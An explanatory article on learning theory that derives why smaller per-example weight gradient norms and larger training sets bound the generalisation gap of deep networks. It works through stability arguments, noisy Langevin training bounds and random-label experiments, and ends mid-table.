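# Why smaller weight gradient norms and larger datasets should predict better generalisation in deep networks

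## What exactly is claimed, and about which gradient norm?

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, a training algorithm runs the network on a collection of examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the errors. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats. This direction is opposite to the gradient, which lists the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. The norm of a gradient is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Generalisation is how well the trained network does on examples outside that collection, and learning theory is the field that tries to explain and predict it.

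The claim is that smaller gradient norms and larger datasets should go with a smaller difference between a network's performance on new data and on its training data. The relevant norm is that of each example's own gradient, throughout training. Each training step follows the average gradient over all n examples, so a single example contributes only its own gradient divided by n. If these contributions stay small throughout training, the finished network should depend little on whether any one example was included, and so should do about as well on new examples as on those it was trained on.

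In *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, Li, Luo and Qiao (2019) proved one precise version for training with random noise added to the weights at every step. The expected difference between training and test loss is at most a constant divided by n, the number of training examples, times the square root of the sum of squared gradient norms over training, with each term weighted by step size and noise level. Doubling n while the gradient norms stay fixed halves this bound, as does halving every gradient norm while n stays fixed.

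"Predict" can mean putting an upper bound on the gap between training and test performance, or ranking networks by how well they generalise, and a measure can do one without the other. Theorems give bounds, while experiments more often test rankings. For example, in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained many image classifiers with different settings and tested whether a given measure ranks them correctly.

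### The gap, and what it leaves open

Write w for the weights, z₁ to zₙ for the training examples and ℓ(w, z) for the loss on one example. The training loss is the average over the examples in hand, (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, zᵢ). The expected loss on new data is the average of ℓ(w, z) over fresh examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is the second minus the first:

gap = expected loss on new data − training loss

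The theory assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Nobody knows that distribution, so researchers estimate the expected loss using a test set held out of training. Papers use the term "generalization error" inconsistently. Li and colleagues mean the gap between expected and training loss, while Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, mean the error rate on new data, so readers have to check which one a theorem is about.

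Training and evaluation can also use different losses. Training usually minimises a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which penalises the network for giving the right answer a low probability, whereas results are often reported as error rates. In Li and colleagues' theorem, the gradients are those of the training loss, but the generalisation gap may be measured with a different loss.

A useless model can have a small gap. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, give the extreme case of a network that has taken no training steps. On ten equally common classes it gets about 90 per cent of the answers wrong, both on the training set and on new data, so its gap is zero. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, note more generally that the gap does not measure how large either error is. Nakai and colleagues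 warn that choosing the run with the smallest gap can mean choosing a less accurate one. Once the training loss is known, the gap is informative about test performance. For a network that fits its training data perfectly, as large networks often do, the gap in error rate equals the error rate on new data.

A bound is a theorem stating that the gap, or the error itself, is at most some number. Some bounds, such as the one by Li and colleagues, hold on average over the random draw of the training set, while others hold with high probability, say for 95 draws in 100. A bound is vacuous when it rules nothing out. For example, a guarantee of "below 300 per cent" is true of every network because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Valle-Pérez and Louis say a good bound should be below 100 per cent and should also change in the same direction as the error when the training set grows. They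 cite work by Nagarajan and Kolter in which some bounds built from the norms of weight matrices rose with more data while the measured error fell. A vacuous bound can still rank networks correctly, so the quantity inside it may be useful.

### Four things called "the gradient norm"

The per-example gradient gᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to all the weights. The average gradient ḡ is the mean of g₁ to gₙ. Full-batch gradient descent moves from one setting of the weights to the next by

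wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ḡ(wₜ)

where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with the average over a small random batch. The sequence w₀, w₁, … up to the final weights is the training path, and all the gradients change along it.

The choice of norm matters because the average gradient can be zero even when the gradients on individual examples are large. Suppose a network has a single weight w and the loss ½(w − y)², whose derivative is w − y, and is trained on two examples with targets y = −3 and y = 3. At w = 0 the two gradients are +3 and −3. Their average is 0, so gradient descent stops, even though the mean squared gradient is (9 + 9)/2 = 9 and the training loss is 4.5. If either example were removed, gradient descent would move the weight to fit the other.

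The average and the mean square differ by the gradient variance, which measures how much the examples disagree. It is the mean squared distance of the per-example gradients from their average, (1/n) Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖². Expanding the square gives the mean of ‖gᵢ‖², minus twice ‖ḡ‖², plus ‖ḡ‖², and so

(1/n) Σ ‖gᵢ‖² = ‖ḡ‖² + gradient variance

The table sets the example beside a second one, in which both gradients are +3.

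| Quantity | Formula | Gradients +3 and −3 | Gradients +3 and +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the average gradient | ‖ḡ‖² | 0 | 9 |
| Gradient variance | (1/n) Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² | 9 | 0 |
| Mean squared per-example norm | (1/n) Σ ‖gᵢ‖² | 9 | 9 |

Each row is a quantity that a paper might call the size of the gradient. A fourth meaning is any of these quantities summed over the training steps instead of measured at a single step.

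The theorems mostly use sums over the training path. Li and colleagues sum the mean squared per-example gradient norm. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Yang and Chaudhari, 2025) derives an equation for an estimate of the generalisation gap, where the driving term at every moment of training is the gradient variance divided by n − 1. Neither result depends on the average gradient at the end of training, which people with a background in optimisation are likely to think of first. A vanishing average gradient shows that training has settled, which can happen even when the network has learned nothing useful.

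The average gradient can be far smaller than the gradients of individual examples. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gradient noise scale, the ratio of the gradient variance to the squared average gradient, in 433 training runs. The ratio reached tens of thousands for image classifiers and about a million for language models, counting each token of text as one example. It stayed in the hundreds for diffusion models, which generate images. At a ratio of 10,000, the average gradient contributes only about one ten-thousandth of the mean squared per-example norm. The per-example norm and the variance are then nearly equal, and the average gradient is almost no use for estimating either.

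Training software typically plots the norm of a batch gradient, which is another quantity again. For a random batch of B examples, the expected squared norm is ‖ḡ‖² plus the gradient variance divided by B. A batch of one reduces this to the identity above. With a noise scale of 10,000 and a batch of 1,000, the squared plotted norm is about 11 times the squared norm of the average gradient and about 1/900 of the mean squared per-example norm. Doubling the batch size lowers the plotted curve without changing any example's gradient. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) gives the exact correction for batches drawn without repeats, where the variance term shrinks to zero as the batch grows to the whole training set.

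The gradients above are all derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. We can also differentiate the loss with respect to the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the norm of that gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the input. A result about input gradients is no evidence for the claim about weight gradients. The input gradient has about three thousand entries for a small colour image, while the weight gradient has more than a million for even a modest network. Nakai and colleagues list the two norms as separate measures, alongside the gradient variance during training, the gradient variance at the final weights and the noise scale.

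### Why counting parameters was not enough

Older explanations of generalisation were based on the set of functions a network could represent. If the set is small or simple, few of its members can fit the training data by luck, and one that does fit will probably do well on new data. Learning theory measures the richness of the set by its capacity, which for neural networks grows with the number of weights. Low capacity gives a generalisation guarantee for every function in the set at once, whatever the training algorithm does.

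Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". This left no relation between pictures and labels to learn. They then trained the same networks with the same settings as on the true labels, and repeated the experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracies in per cent and the gap in percentage points, all without explicit regularisation (the usual devices for discouraging memorisation, such as shrinking the weights).

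| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0 | 85.75 | 14.25 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100.0 | 9.78 | 90.22 |
| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0 | 52.39 | 47.61 |
| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | random | 100.0 | 10.48 | 89.52 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53 | 59.80 | 39.73 |
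| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20 | 0.11 | 95.09 |

The networks memorised the random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. They could also fit images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the generalisation gap widened steadily with the share randomised. Regularisation did not make the old account hold either, since Inception V3 still fitted 91 per cent of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay switched on.

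The two runs of the small Inception network share the same architecture, training algorithm and number of examples, and the network has 1,649,402 weights in both. An explanation that uses only these factors has to give the same bound for both runs. To hold for the random-label run, the bound must allow a gap of 90 points, which makes it too loose to be useful for the run with a gap of 14. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that comes to roughly 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

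Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why we also cannot dismiss the network's nominal capacity by supposing that training reaches only a small and simple part of what the network could represent. If training could reach only simple functions, it would have got stuck on the random labels with a high training error, and it did not. The classical theorems remain true, but large networks do not meet their conditions. The experiment does not rule out every older bound, because some take the data into account, for example through how confidently the network separates the classes.

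Explaining the experiment requires a quantity that depends on the labels, so that it can differ between the runs on true and random labels. Hardt and Recht observe in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that optimisation drives the training loss to zero in both cases, so a proof that training converges may reveal nothing about generalisation. The gradients during training are a better candidate. Zhang and colleagues noted that random labels produce large prediction errors, and therefore large gradients, early in training. Li and colleagues later measured a much larger sum of squared gradient norms on random labels than on true ones.

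Li and colleagues note that when a network perfectly fits random labels with ten classes, any valid bound on the generalisation gap must be at least 0.9, so a bound that is loose by even a factor of two is vacuous. The gap stays at 0.9 as the dataset grows, as long as the network can still memorise all of it. In a bound of the form "constant over n, times the square root of the accumulated squared norm", the accumulated squared norm on random labels must therefore grow at least as fast as n².

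## Why should one example's gradient, divided by the number of examples, matter?

The generalisation gap can be worked out from how much including an example in training lowers the network's loss on that example. Algorithmic stability means this reduction is small.

### Replacing one example

Train a network on z₁ to zₙ and call the final weights w. Then draw a fresh example z′ from the same source, put it in the place of zᵢ, train again from the same starting weights, and call the result w′. The second network has never met zᵢ, so its loss on zᵢ is, on average, the expected loss on new data. The first network did train on zᵢ, so its loss there is, on average, the training loss. Subtracting one from the other gives

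expected gap = E[ ℓ(w′, zᵢ) − ℓ(w, zᵢ) ]

where E is the average over all the random draws. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved this identity for any learning algorithm that ignores the order of its examples. It is exact, and the size of the network does not enter into it. Capacity does not enter either. The k-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new point by looking at the few training points closest to it, can represent functions of unlimited complexity, so capacity theory gives no guarantee for it. But replacing one training point changes its predictions only nearby, and Bousquet and Elisseeff recall that researchers used this fact to bound its error in the 1970s.

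To turn the identity into a guarantee, we need an upper bound on its right-hand side, and the usual choice is uniform stability. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one example in any training set changes the expected loss on any test example by at most ε. The expected gap is then also at most ε.

### One step of training

Suppose training consists of a single full-batch step of size η from weights w₀ chosen before seeing the data. The two runs share n − 1 examples, whose gradients at w₀ are identical and cancel. With g′ for the gradient on the replacement z′, what remains is

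w′ − w = (η/n)(gᵢ − g′)

For a small step, the change in the loss on zᵢ is approximately the dot product of its gradient with this shift:

ℓ(w′, zᵢ) − ℓ(w, zᵢ) ≈ (η/n)(‖gᵢ‖² − gᵢ·g′)

If the two gradients are unrelated, their dot product is about zero and the loss on zᵢ rises by η‖gᵢ‖²/n. With a step size of 0.1, a squared gradient norm of 25 and 1,000 examples, the rise is 0.1 × 25 / 1,000 = 0.0025. The norm is squared because the gradient determines both how far the example moves the weights and how much the example's loss changes in response. The rise halves if n doubles and quadruples if every gradient doubles in length.

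When the gradients are similar, training on the replacement also lowers the loss on zᵢ, so the effect is smaller. Averaged over random draws, the dot product gᵢ·g′ equals the squared norm of the mean gradient over the whole data source. The expected gap after one step is therefore η/n times the gradient variance. In the earlier example with targets of −3 and 3, if both targets are equally likely and training starts at w = 0, the variance is 9, and calculating the expected gap directly also gives exactly 9η/n.

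Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, derived the same growth rate and used it to predict how much of each training step's improvement also appears on new data. By their formula, written in terms of the gradient noise scale, the expected fall in test loss is 1/(1 + noise scale/n) times the expected fall in training loss, where n is the number of training examples. At a noise scale of 10,000, the expected fall in test loss is 83 per cent of the expected fall in training loss with 50,000 examples, and 9 per cent with 1,000.

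They checked the formula on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using full-batch training with a step size of 0.001. They varied the training set from 1,000 to 15,000 images, the share of random labels from zero to one half, and the width of the network. Early in training, the predicted and measured ratios agreed closely. Later they scattered but stayed strongly correlated up to the last measurement, at 2,500 passes. The derivation assumes that training and test gradients still follow the same distribution, which stops being true once the weights begin to fit the training set.

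### Many steps

After the first step the two runs are at different weights, so the shared examples no longer cancel exactly. Write dₜ for the difference between the runs at step t. To a first approximation,

dₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηH) dₜ + (η/n)(gᵢ − g′)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the loss on the shared examples. The last term is the same small push as before, renewed at each step. The first term is what training does to the differences already there. In a direction where the curvature is h, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh.

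The table continues the example with η = 0.1 and n = 1,000. It assumes that the two gradients are at right angles, have length 5 and stay constant, so each step adds a push of about 0.0007 in a direction of fixed curvature.

| Curvature in that direction | Factor per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (the loss curves upwards, like a bowl) | 0.9 | 0.007 |
| 0 (the slope is constant) | 1.0 | 0.07 |
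| −1 (the loss curves downwards, like a hilltop) | 1.1 | 97 |

In the bowl, the slopes push the runs back together, so the distance between them levels off. On the hilltop, a small difference puts the runs on slightly different slopes, which drive them further apart, so the distance grows exponentially. A real loss surface would change shape long before the distance reached 97, so that figure only shows how fast the distance can grow. The losses of deep networks are not convex, meaning they have negative curvature in some places, so this exponential growth can occur in them.

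*Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that the instability of ordinary SGD with a constant step size can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The proof constructs a smooth non-convex loss and two training sets differing in one example for which this happens. A proof that rules out exponential growth for neural networks must therefore use a more specific property of the loss or the data than smoothness.

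### The theorems of Hardt, Recht and Singer

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) used this idea to prove guarantees for SGD that allow many passes over the data. Earlier guarantees had mostly covered one-pass training. They analyse SGD with one example per step, so each step has a 1/n chance of using the replaced example. This chance is the source of the factor 1/n, which in full-batch training comes from averaging.

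All three theorems assume bounded gradients and smoothness. The Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on the gradient norm of every possible example, at all weights the algorithm might visit. If the smoothness constant is β, moving the weights by a distance d changes a gradient by at most βd. A loss is γ-strongly convex if its curvature is at least γ in every direction, for some positive γ. In the table, T is the number of steps, ηₜ is the size of step t, c is a constant that sets the step sizes, and q = βc.

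| Loss on each example | Step sizes | Upper bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | at most 2/β | (2L²/n) × sum of the step sizes |
| γ-strongly convex | constant, at most 1/β | 2L²/(γn) |
| Non-convex, between 0 and 1 | never increasing, ηₜ at most c/t | (1 + 1/q)/(n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(q+1)) × T^(q/(q+1)) |

In the convex proof, when both runs use the same example, a step size of at most 2/β cannot increase the distance between their weights. When they use different examples, which happens with probability 1/n, each run moves by at most ηₜL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηₜL. The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2ηₜL/n per step. Summing over the steps bounds the expected distance between the final weights, and multiplying by L bounds the expected difference in loss. This is the one-step calculation again, with the largest possible squared gradient norm, L², in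 place of the actual one and an extra factor of two.

With strong convexity, each step on a shared example also shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − ηγ. This shrinkage offsets the new differences, so the bound does not depend on how long training lasts. Because a strongly convex loss has unbounded gradients far from its minimum, the theorem restricts the weights to a bounded region.

For non-convex losses, a shared step can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to 1 + ηₜβ. Hardt and colleagues bound the effect of this growth by noting that the runs are identical until SGD first draws the replaced example, which happens within the first t₀ steps with probability at most t₀/n. If the step sizes shrink like c/t, the steps are probably small by the time the runs separate. Choosing t₀ to balance the risk of early separation against later growth gives the bound in the table. With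 q = 1, the bound scales like √T/n, so for one pass over the data it shrinks like 1/√n.

Full-batch gradient descent uses every example from the first step, so it has no such quiet period. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it on non-convex losses. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, bounded the distance between two full-batch runs in the limit of very small steps. Their bound is (2L/βn)(e^(βt) − 1), where t is the training time, the sum of the step sizes. It shrinks as n increases, but it still grows exponentially with t.

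Yikai Zhang and colleagues used a matching example to show that the convex bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. They also tightened the non-convex bound for SGD with shrinking step sizes, over a wide range of training lengths.

Hardt and colleagues also trained pairs of real networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example, and recorded the distance between their weights every 100 updates. The networks included image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a small language model. The distance grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. It tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap, and halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap. The networks were small by later standards, but the results suggest that the exponential worst case describes ordinary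 training poorly.

### What a worst-case constant costs

L and β must hold for every example and every setting of the weights, so one extreme example at one extreme setting can determine their values. For a linear model with squared loss, no finite L exists, because the gradient keeps growing as the weights move away from the solution. Li and colleagues note that in deep networks L is typically much larger than the gradient norms that occur during training.

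In *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017) trained a convolutional network with about 18,000 weights on MNIST. The largest gradient norm they recorded was 78.72, and the largest Hessian norm was 1,692. The true constants are at least this large. With L = 78.72, the convex bound for the single step of size 0.1 with 1,000 examples is 1.24, about 500 times the 0.0025 from the earlier calculation, which used a squared norm of 25.

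The smoothness constant is an even bigger problem in the non-convex theorem. With these two values, 60,000 examples and one pass, setting c = 0.001 gives a bound of about 0.07, which looks useful for a loss between 0 and 1. But the step sizes c/t add up to less than 0.012 over the pass, so the network barely trains. With c = 0.1, which makes the first step an ordinary size, the bound is 0.98 and almost uninformative. Practitioners mostly use step sizes that fall far more slowly than c/t. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) still reviews the theorem with the c/t condition.

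Better constants would not make uniform stability give a useful bound for networks that can memorise, because its definition covers every possible training set, including sets with random labels. Like a bound based on capacity, a stability bound must therefore allow for the 90-point gap of the random-label experiment even when the labels are true.

### Replacing the constants with measured quantities

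Kuzborskij and Lampert replace the worst training set with the average one. Their on-average stability is the expected change in loss when both the training set and the replacement come from the actual data source. This lets the bound depend on where training starts and on how noisy the gradients are. For convex losses, one-pass training and step sizes of c/√t, the bound is of the order of

√(c × excess loss at the start) × T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n

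The excess loss is the expected loss at the starting weights minus the lowest achievable expected loss, and σ² is an upper limit on the gradient variance during training. If the network starts near a good solution and the examples have mostly similar gradients, training on one example instead of another makes little difference. The corresponding bound of Hardt and colleagues has L² in place of σ. The proof of the bound with σ still assumes that some finite L exists, and Lei and Ying (2020) observe in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* that it removes only one of the two factors of L.

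For non-convex losses, Kuzborskij and Lampert replace β in the exponent with a quantity that depends on the average curvature at the starting weights, the starting loss and the gradient variance. On the MNIST network, their bound was roughly ten times smaller than the one from Hardt and colleagues. This comparison illustrates the formula but does not give a guarantee for the network, because they used c = 0.001, which is larger than their theorem allows. The theorem requires c to be at most 1/β, or about 0.0006 here, and a further condition involving β and the number of steps lowers the limit to below one billionth for any run longer than about a hundred steps.

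Lei and Ying remove the need for L altogether, using a link between an example's gradient and its loss. Suppose the loss is never negative and is β-smooth. A step of size 1/β against the gradient then lowers it by at least ‖g‖²/(2β). Since the loss cannot fall below zero, it must have been at least that large to begin with, so

‖g‖² ≤ 2β × loss

An example that the network already fits well can therefore have only a small weight gradient. With the β of 1,692 measured on MNIST, a loss of 0.1 limits the gradient norm to 18, and a loss of 0.01 limits it to 5.8.

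For convex losses and step sizes of at most 2/β, this gives a bound on the distance between the two runs, averaged over which example is replaced:

average distance ≤ (2/n) × Σ ηₜ E√(2β × training loss at step t)

Hardt and colleagues have the same formula with L in place of the square root. Steps taken after the training loss has fallen now add little, so long training need not hurt. A dataset whose loss falls slowly, as with random labels, gets a larger bound than one the model fits quickly. Lei and Ying also avoid L when they convert distance into a gap. If ε² is the average squared distance between the runs, the expected gap is at most

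βε²/2 + ε√(2β × final training loss)

When the model fits its training data almost perfectly, the second term is close to zero and the gap shrinks with the square of the distance. If some setting of the weights has zero expected loss, the expected loss on new data after about n steps of constant size shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The argument based on L gives only 1/√n, even in this case.

These results no longer depend on the worst gradient, but they still depend on the worst curvature, β. When Lei and Ying extend their recursion to non-convex losses, each step can multiply the average squared distance by slightly more than (1 + ηβ)², where η is the step size. With η = 0.01 and β = 1,692, that factor is more than 300 per step. Li and colleagues' bound for training with added noise has no such factor, and Yang and Chaudhari's equation uses the curvature encountered during training.

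## How does adding noise to training turn gradient norms into a guarantee?

The exponential growth disappears from the proofs when training adds random noise to the weights. Langevin training takes an ordinary full-batch step and then shifts every weight by its own Gaussian random number:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − γₜ ḡ(wₜ₋₁) + noise of variance σₜ²/2 in each weight

Here γₜ is the size of step t and σₜ sets the noise level. When each step uses a random batch instead of the full training set, the method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

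### Comparing distributions instead of points

Without added noise, full-batch training from fixed starting weights always ends at the same final weights. Replacing one training example moves them, and a stability proof has to bound how far. With added noise, the final weights are random, so the proof can instead bound how much the replacement changes their distribution. That change can be very small even if a run on one dataset usually ends far from a run on the other.

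Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* with a loss surface that has two valleys separated by a ridge. If noiseless training passes close to the ridge, changing one example can send it into the other valley and produce a very different network. With noise, a run near the ridge may end in either valley, and changing one example only slightly alters the probability of each. They argue that the random choice of batches in SGD is a weaker remedy because it is not smooth enough.

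The KL divergence measures how much the distribution has changed. For distributions Q and P with densities q and p, KL(Q, P) is the average of log(q/p) over weights drawn from Q. It is zero when the two are the same. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between Q and P by at most √(KL/2). One such event is the network misclassifying a given image, so a small KL divergence limits the change in error rate, even if training follows the gradients of a different loss.

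Applying the same operation to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. A gradient step on the shared examples is such an operation, so it cannot make the two runs' distributions easier to tell apart, even where the loss curves downwards and the step can multiply the distance between the runs. The proof therefore does not need the smoothness constant.

### From one example's gradient to the bound

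Li and colleagues start from a reference distribution P over the weights, called a prior, which can be any distribution that does not depend on the training set. They choose the distribution that Langevin training would produce if one example were blank, with zero loss and zero gradient at all weights, averaged over random draws of the other n − 1 examples.

Let Q be the distribution of the weights when a real example z replaces the blank. Weights drawn from P do not depend on z, so their loss on z, averaged over z, equals their loss on new data. Suppose the loss never exceeds C. By Pinsker's inequality, moving from P to Q changes the average loss on z by at most 2C√(KL/2), and the average loss on new data by at most the same amount. The gap is the difference between these two losses under Q, so it is at most 4C√(KL/2) = 2√2 C√KL.

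The next task is to calculate the KL divergence for a single step. Start both runs from the same weights. The next weights are Gaussian in both cases, with the same variance σ²/2 per weight. The means differ only by the contribution of z, which is γg/n, where g is the gradient on z. For two Gaussians with equal variance s² per weight and means a distance m apart, the KL divergence is m²/(2s²). For this step it is therefore

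γ²‖g‖² / (σ²n²)

The chain rule for KL divergence extends this to the whole of training. The divergence between two random paths is the sum, over all steps, of the average divergence of each step given the path so far. Each term compares the two procedures from the same weights, so the one-step formula applies at every step, and there is no need to track how two runs separate. The divergence between the distributions of the final weights is at most the divergence between the full paths.

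Finally, any of the n training examples could have played the part of z, so Li and colleagues average over all of them. Because the square root is a concave function, moving the average inside it can only make the bound larger. The result is

expected gap ≤ (2√2 C/n) × √( E Σₜ (γₜ/σₜ)² Gₜ )

- C is the upper limit on the loss in which the gap is measured, and n is the number of training examples.
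- γₜ is the step size and σₜ the noise level at step t, and the sum runs over all T steps.
- Gₜ is the mean squared per-example gradient norm, (1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖², at the weights just before step t.
- E is the average over random training sets and random noise.

This full-batch theorem does not require convexity, smoothness or small steps. Its bound has the same factor 1/n as the one-step calculation for noiseless training, but grows with the gradient norm instead of its square. This is because the gradient here determines only how far the example moves the weights, while the constant C covers the loss's response to that movement, however strong.

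### A worked example

Take C = 1, as for an error rate, (γ/σ)² = 12.5 at every step, 10,000 steps, a mean squared gradient norm of 1 and 60,000 examples. Since 2√2 × √12.5 = 10, the bound simplifies to

(10/n) × √(accumulated squared gradient norm)

The accumulated squared gradient norm is 10,000, its square root is 100, and the bound is 1,000/60,000 = 0.0167. The expected error rate on new data is then at most 1.7 percentage points above the training error.

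If the mean squared gradient norm is 100 instead of 1, the bound rises to 0.167. Cutting the dataset to 6,000 examples, training for a million steps, or making σ ten times smaller would each have the same effect. At 0.167 the bound is still informative, but two such changes together raise it to 1.67, which is vacuous.

### The price of random batches

With random batches, the next weights follow a mixture of Gaussians, one for each possible batch. A given example appears in a batch of size b with probability b/n, and moves the mean by γg/b when it does. The factor b cancels when these are multiplied, and Li and colleagues obtain the same formula with 8.12 in place of 2√2.

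The theorem for batches requires that a batch contain at most half the training set and that the step size be at most σ/(20L), where L is again the worst-case gradient norm. At the noise level of the worked example, the second condition requires every gradient norm to stay below 0.014. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, object that this condition severely limits where the theorem applies. Li and colleagues allow L to be the largest gradient norm in the training set at the current weights, which can be kept small by clipping, or shortening any gradient above a chosen length. The 20 can also be replaced with 2, but this raises the constant from 8.12 to 84.4.

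### Experiments with true and random labels

Li and colleagues tested whether the bound separates true labels from random ones. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units on 10,000 MNIST digits, using full-batch Langevin training with the same noise level as the worked example, σ = 0.2√2 γ. They randomised different shares of the labels, repeated the experiment five times on fresh samples of digits, and estimated the mean squared gradient norm at each step from 200 random examples.

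Randomising more of the labels increased both the gap and the bound, and the two curves had similar shapes during training. With true labels, the gradients became much smaller late in training, so the bound almost stopped growing. Memorising 10,000 completely random labels produces a gap of 0.9, and the theorem implies that the accumulated squared gradient norm would have to be at least 810,000 at this noise level to allow for that gap.

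The network in this experiment has about 930,000 weights, and each receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.2γ, so the whole noise vector is about 190γ long. By comparison, a gradient step has length γ when the average gradient has norm 1. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new random direction each time, while successive gradient steps add up.

Li and colleagues trained on the full MNIST training set of 60,000 digits with true labels and a noise level of σ = 0.2γ, and the bound stayed below 1. They stopped at 90 per cent training accuracy because full-batch steps were slow.

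They also ran SGLD on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with batches of 500 and noise a hundred times weaker than in the first experiment. The bound again rose with the share of random labels, but it was above 1, and they left the numbers off the plot's axis for the bound. At that noise level, a mean squared gradient norm of 1 is enough to make the bound vacuous by the fourth step. The step sizes also broke the theorem's condition. They reported that the conditions held in a further run on only 250 digits, with clipped gradients and much stronger noise, and that random labels still gave the larger bound.

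Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, later measured how loose the bound is. On four combinations of network and dataset, it was between 160 and 680 times the actual gap. Li and colleagues had given three possible reasons for the looseness:

- The proof covers the whole path, so the same bound holds for the average of all the weights visited or any other function of the path. A bound for the final weights alone could be smaller.
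- The constant in the theorem for random batches may not be the best possible.
- The noise was weak. Stronger noise would lower the bound, but it made fitting random labels very slow.

### Other quantities in place of the gradient norm

The choice of prior largely determines which gradient quantity appears in a bound and how fast the bound shrinks with n. Mou and colleagues proved two bounds before Li and colleagues. One comes from comparing training sets that differ in a single example. It shrinks like 1/n and holds on average over training sets, but it contains a worst-case constant L instead of measured gradients.

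Their other bound uses a prior that does not depend on the data, a Gaussian centred on zero. The difference between the trained weights and the prior then comes from the whole gradient step, rather than one example's share of it. The bound therefore contains the squared norm of the gradient used in training, which is the average gradient in full-batch training. The bound shrinks only as 1/√n, but it holds with high probability over the draw of the training set. With weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, each step's contribution to the bound shrinks exponentially as training continues.

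Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, use mutual information, which measures how much the final weights reveal about the training set as a whole. Their bound on the expected gap is

√( (R²/n) Σₜ ηₜ²L²/σₜ² )

where R measures how widely the loss varies between examples, ηₜ is the step size, and σₜ² is here the full noise variance per weight. L limits every possible update, and the rate is 1/√n. In exchange, the theorem covers momentum, unequal sampling of examples and any function of the training path. Pensia and colleagues also give a high-probability version, but a high level of confidence is expensive. Lowering the permitted failure probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the main term in the required number of examples by ten.

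Negrea and colleagues improve the prior by using the average gradient of the other n − 1 examples to predict the missing gradient. If all the examples have similar gradients, this is a better guess than the zero gradient that a blank example contributes. The means of the two Gaussians then differ by γ/n times the prediction error, which they call the gradient incoherence. In full-batch training, its mean square over the examples is (n/(n − 1))² times the gradient variance. In the earlier example where both gradients are +3, the mean squared norm is 9 but the incoherence is zero. Negrea and colleagues therefore call the dependence on the squared gradient norm "spurious".

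The bound holds on average. It shrinks like 1/n for full-batch training and like 1/√(bn) for batches of size b. An alternative form keeps the 1/n rate for small batches, but with a constant step size it grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square root.

Haghifam and colleagues go further by updating the prior during training. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two candidate examples enters the training set. An observer who knows both candidates and all the other training examples watches the weights and keeps revising a guess about which one was chosen. Each step contributes the squared difference between the candidates' gradients, multiplied by the squared error of the current guess. Once the observer has identified the training example, later gradients add almost nothing, however large they are. Privacy researchers also study how to identify which examples a model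 was trained on, and call this a membership attack.

The table gives Haghifam and colleagues' results at the end of full-batch Langevin training. All entries are percentages, and the networks are convolutional except where marked.

| Data | Measured gap | Bound of Li and colleagues | Bound of Negrea and colleagues | Bound of Haghifam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.55 | 245 | 21 | 17 |
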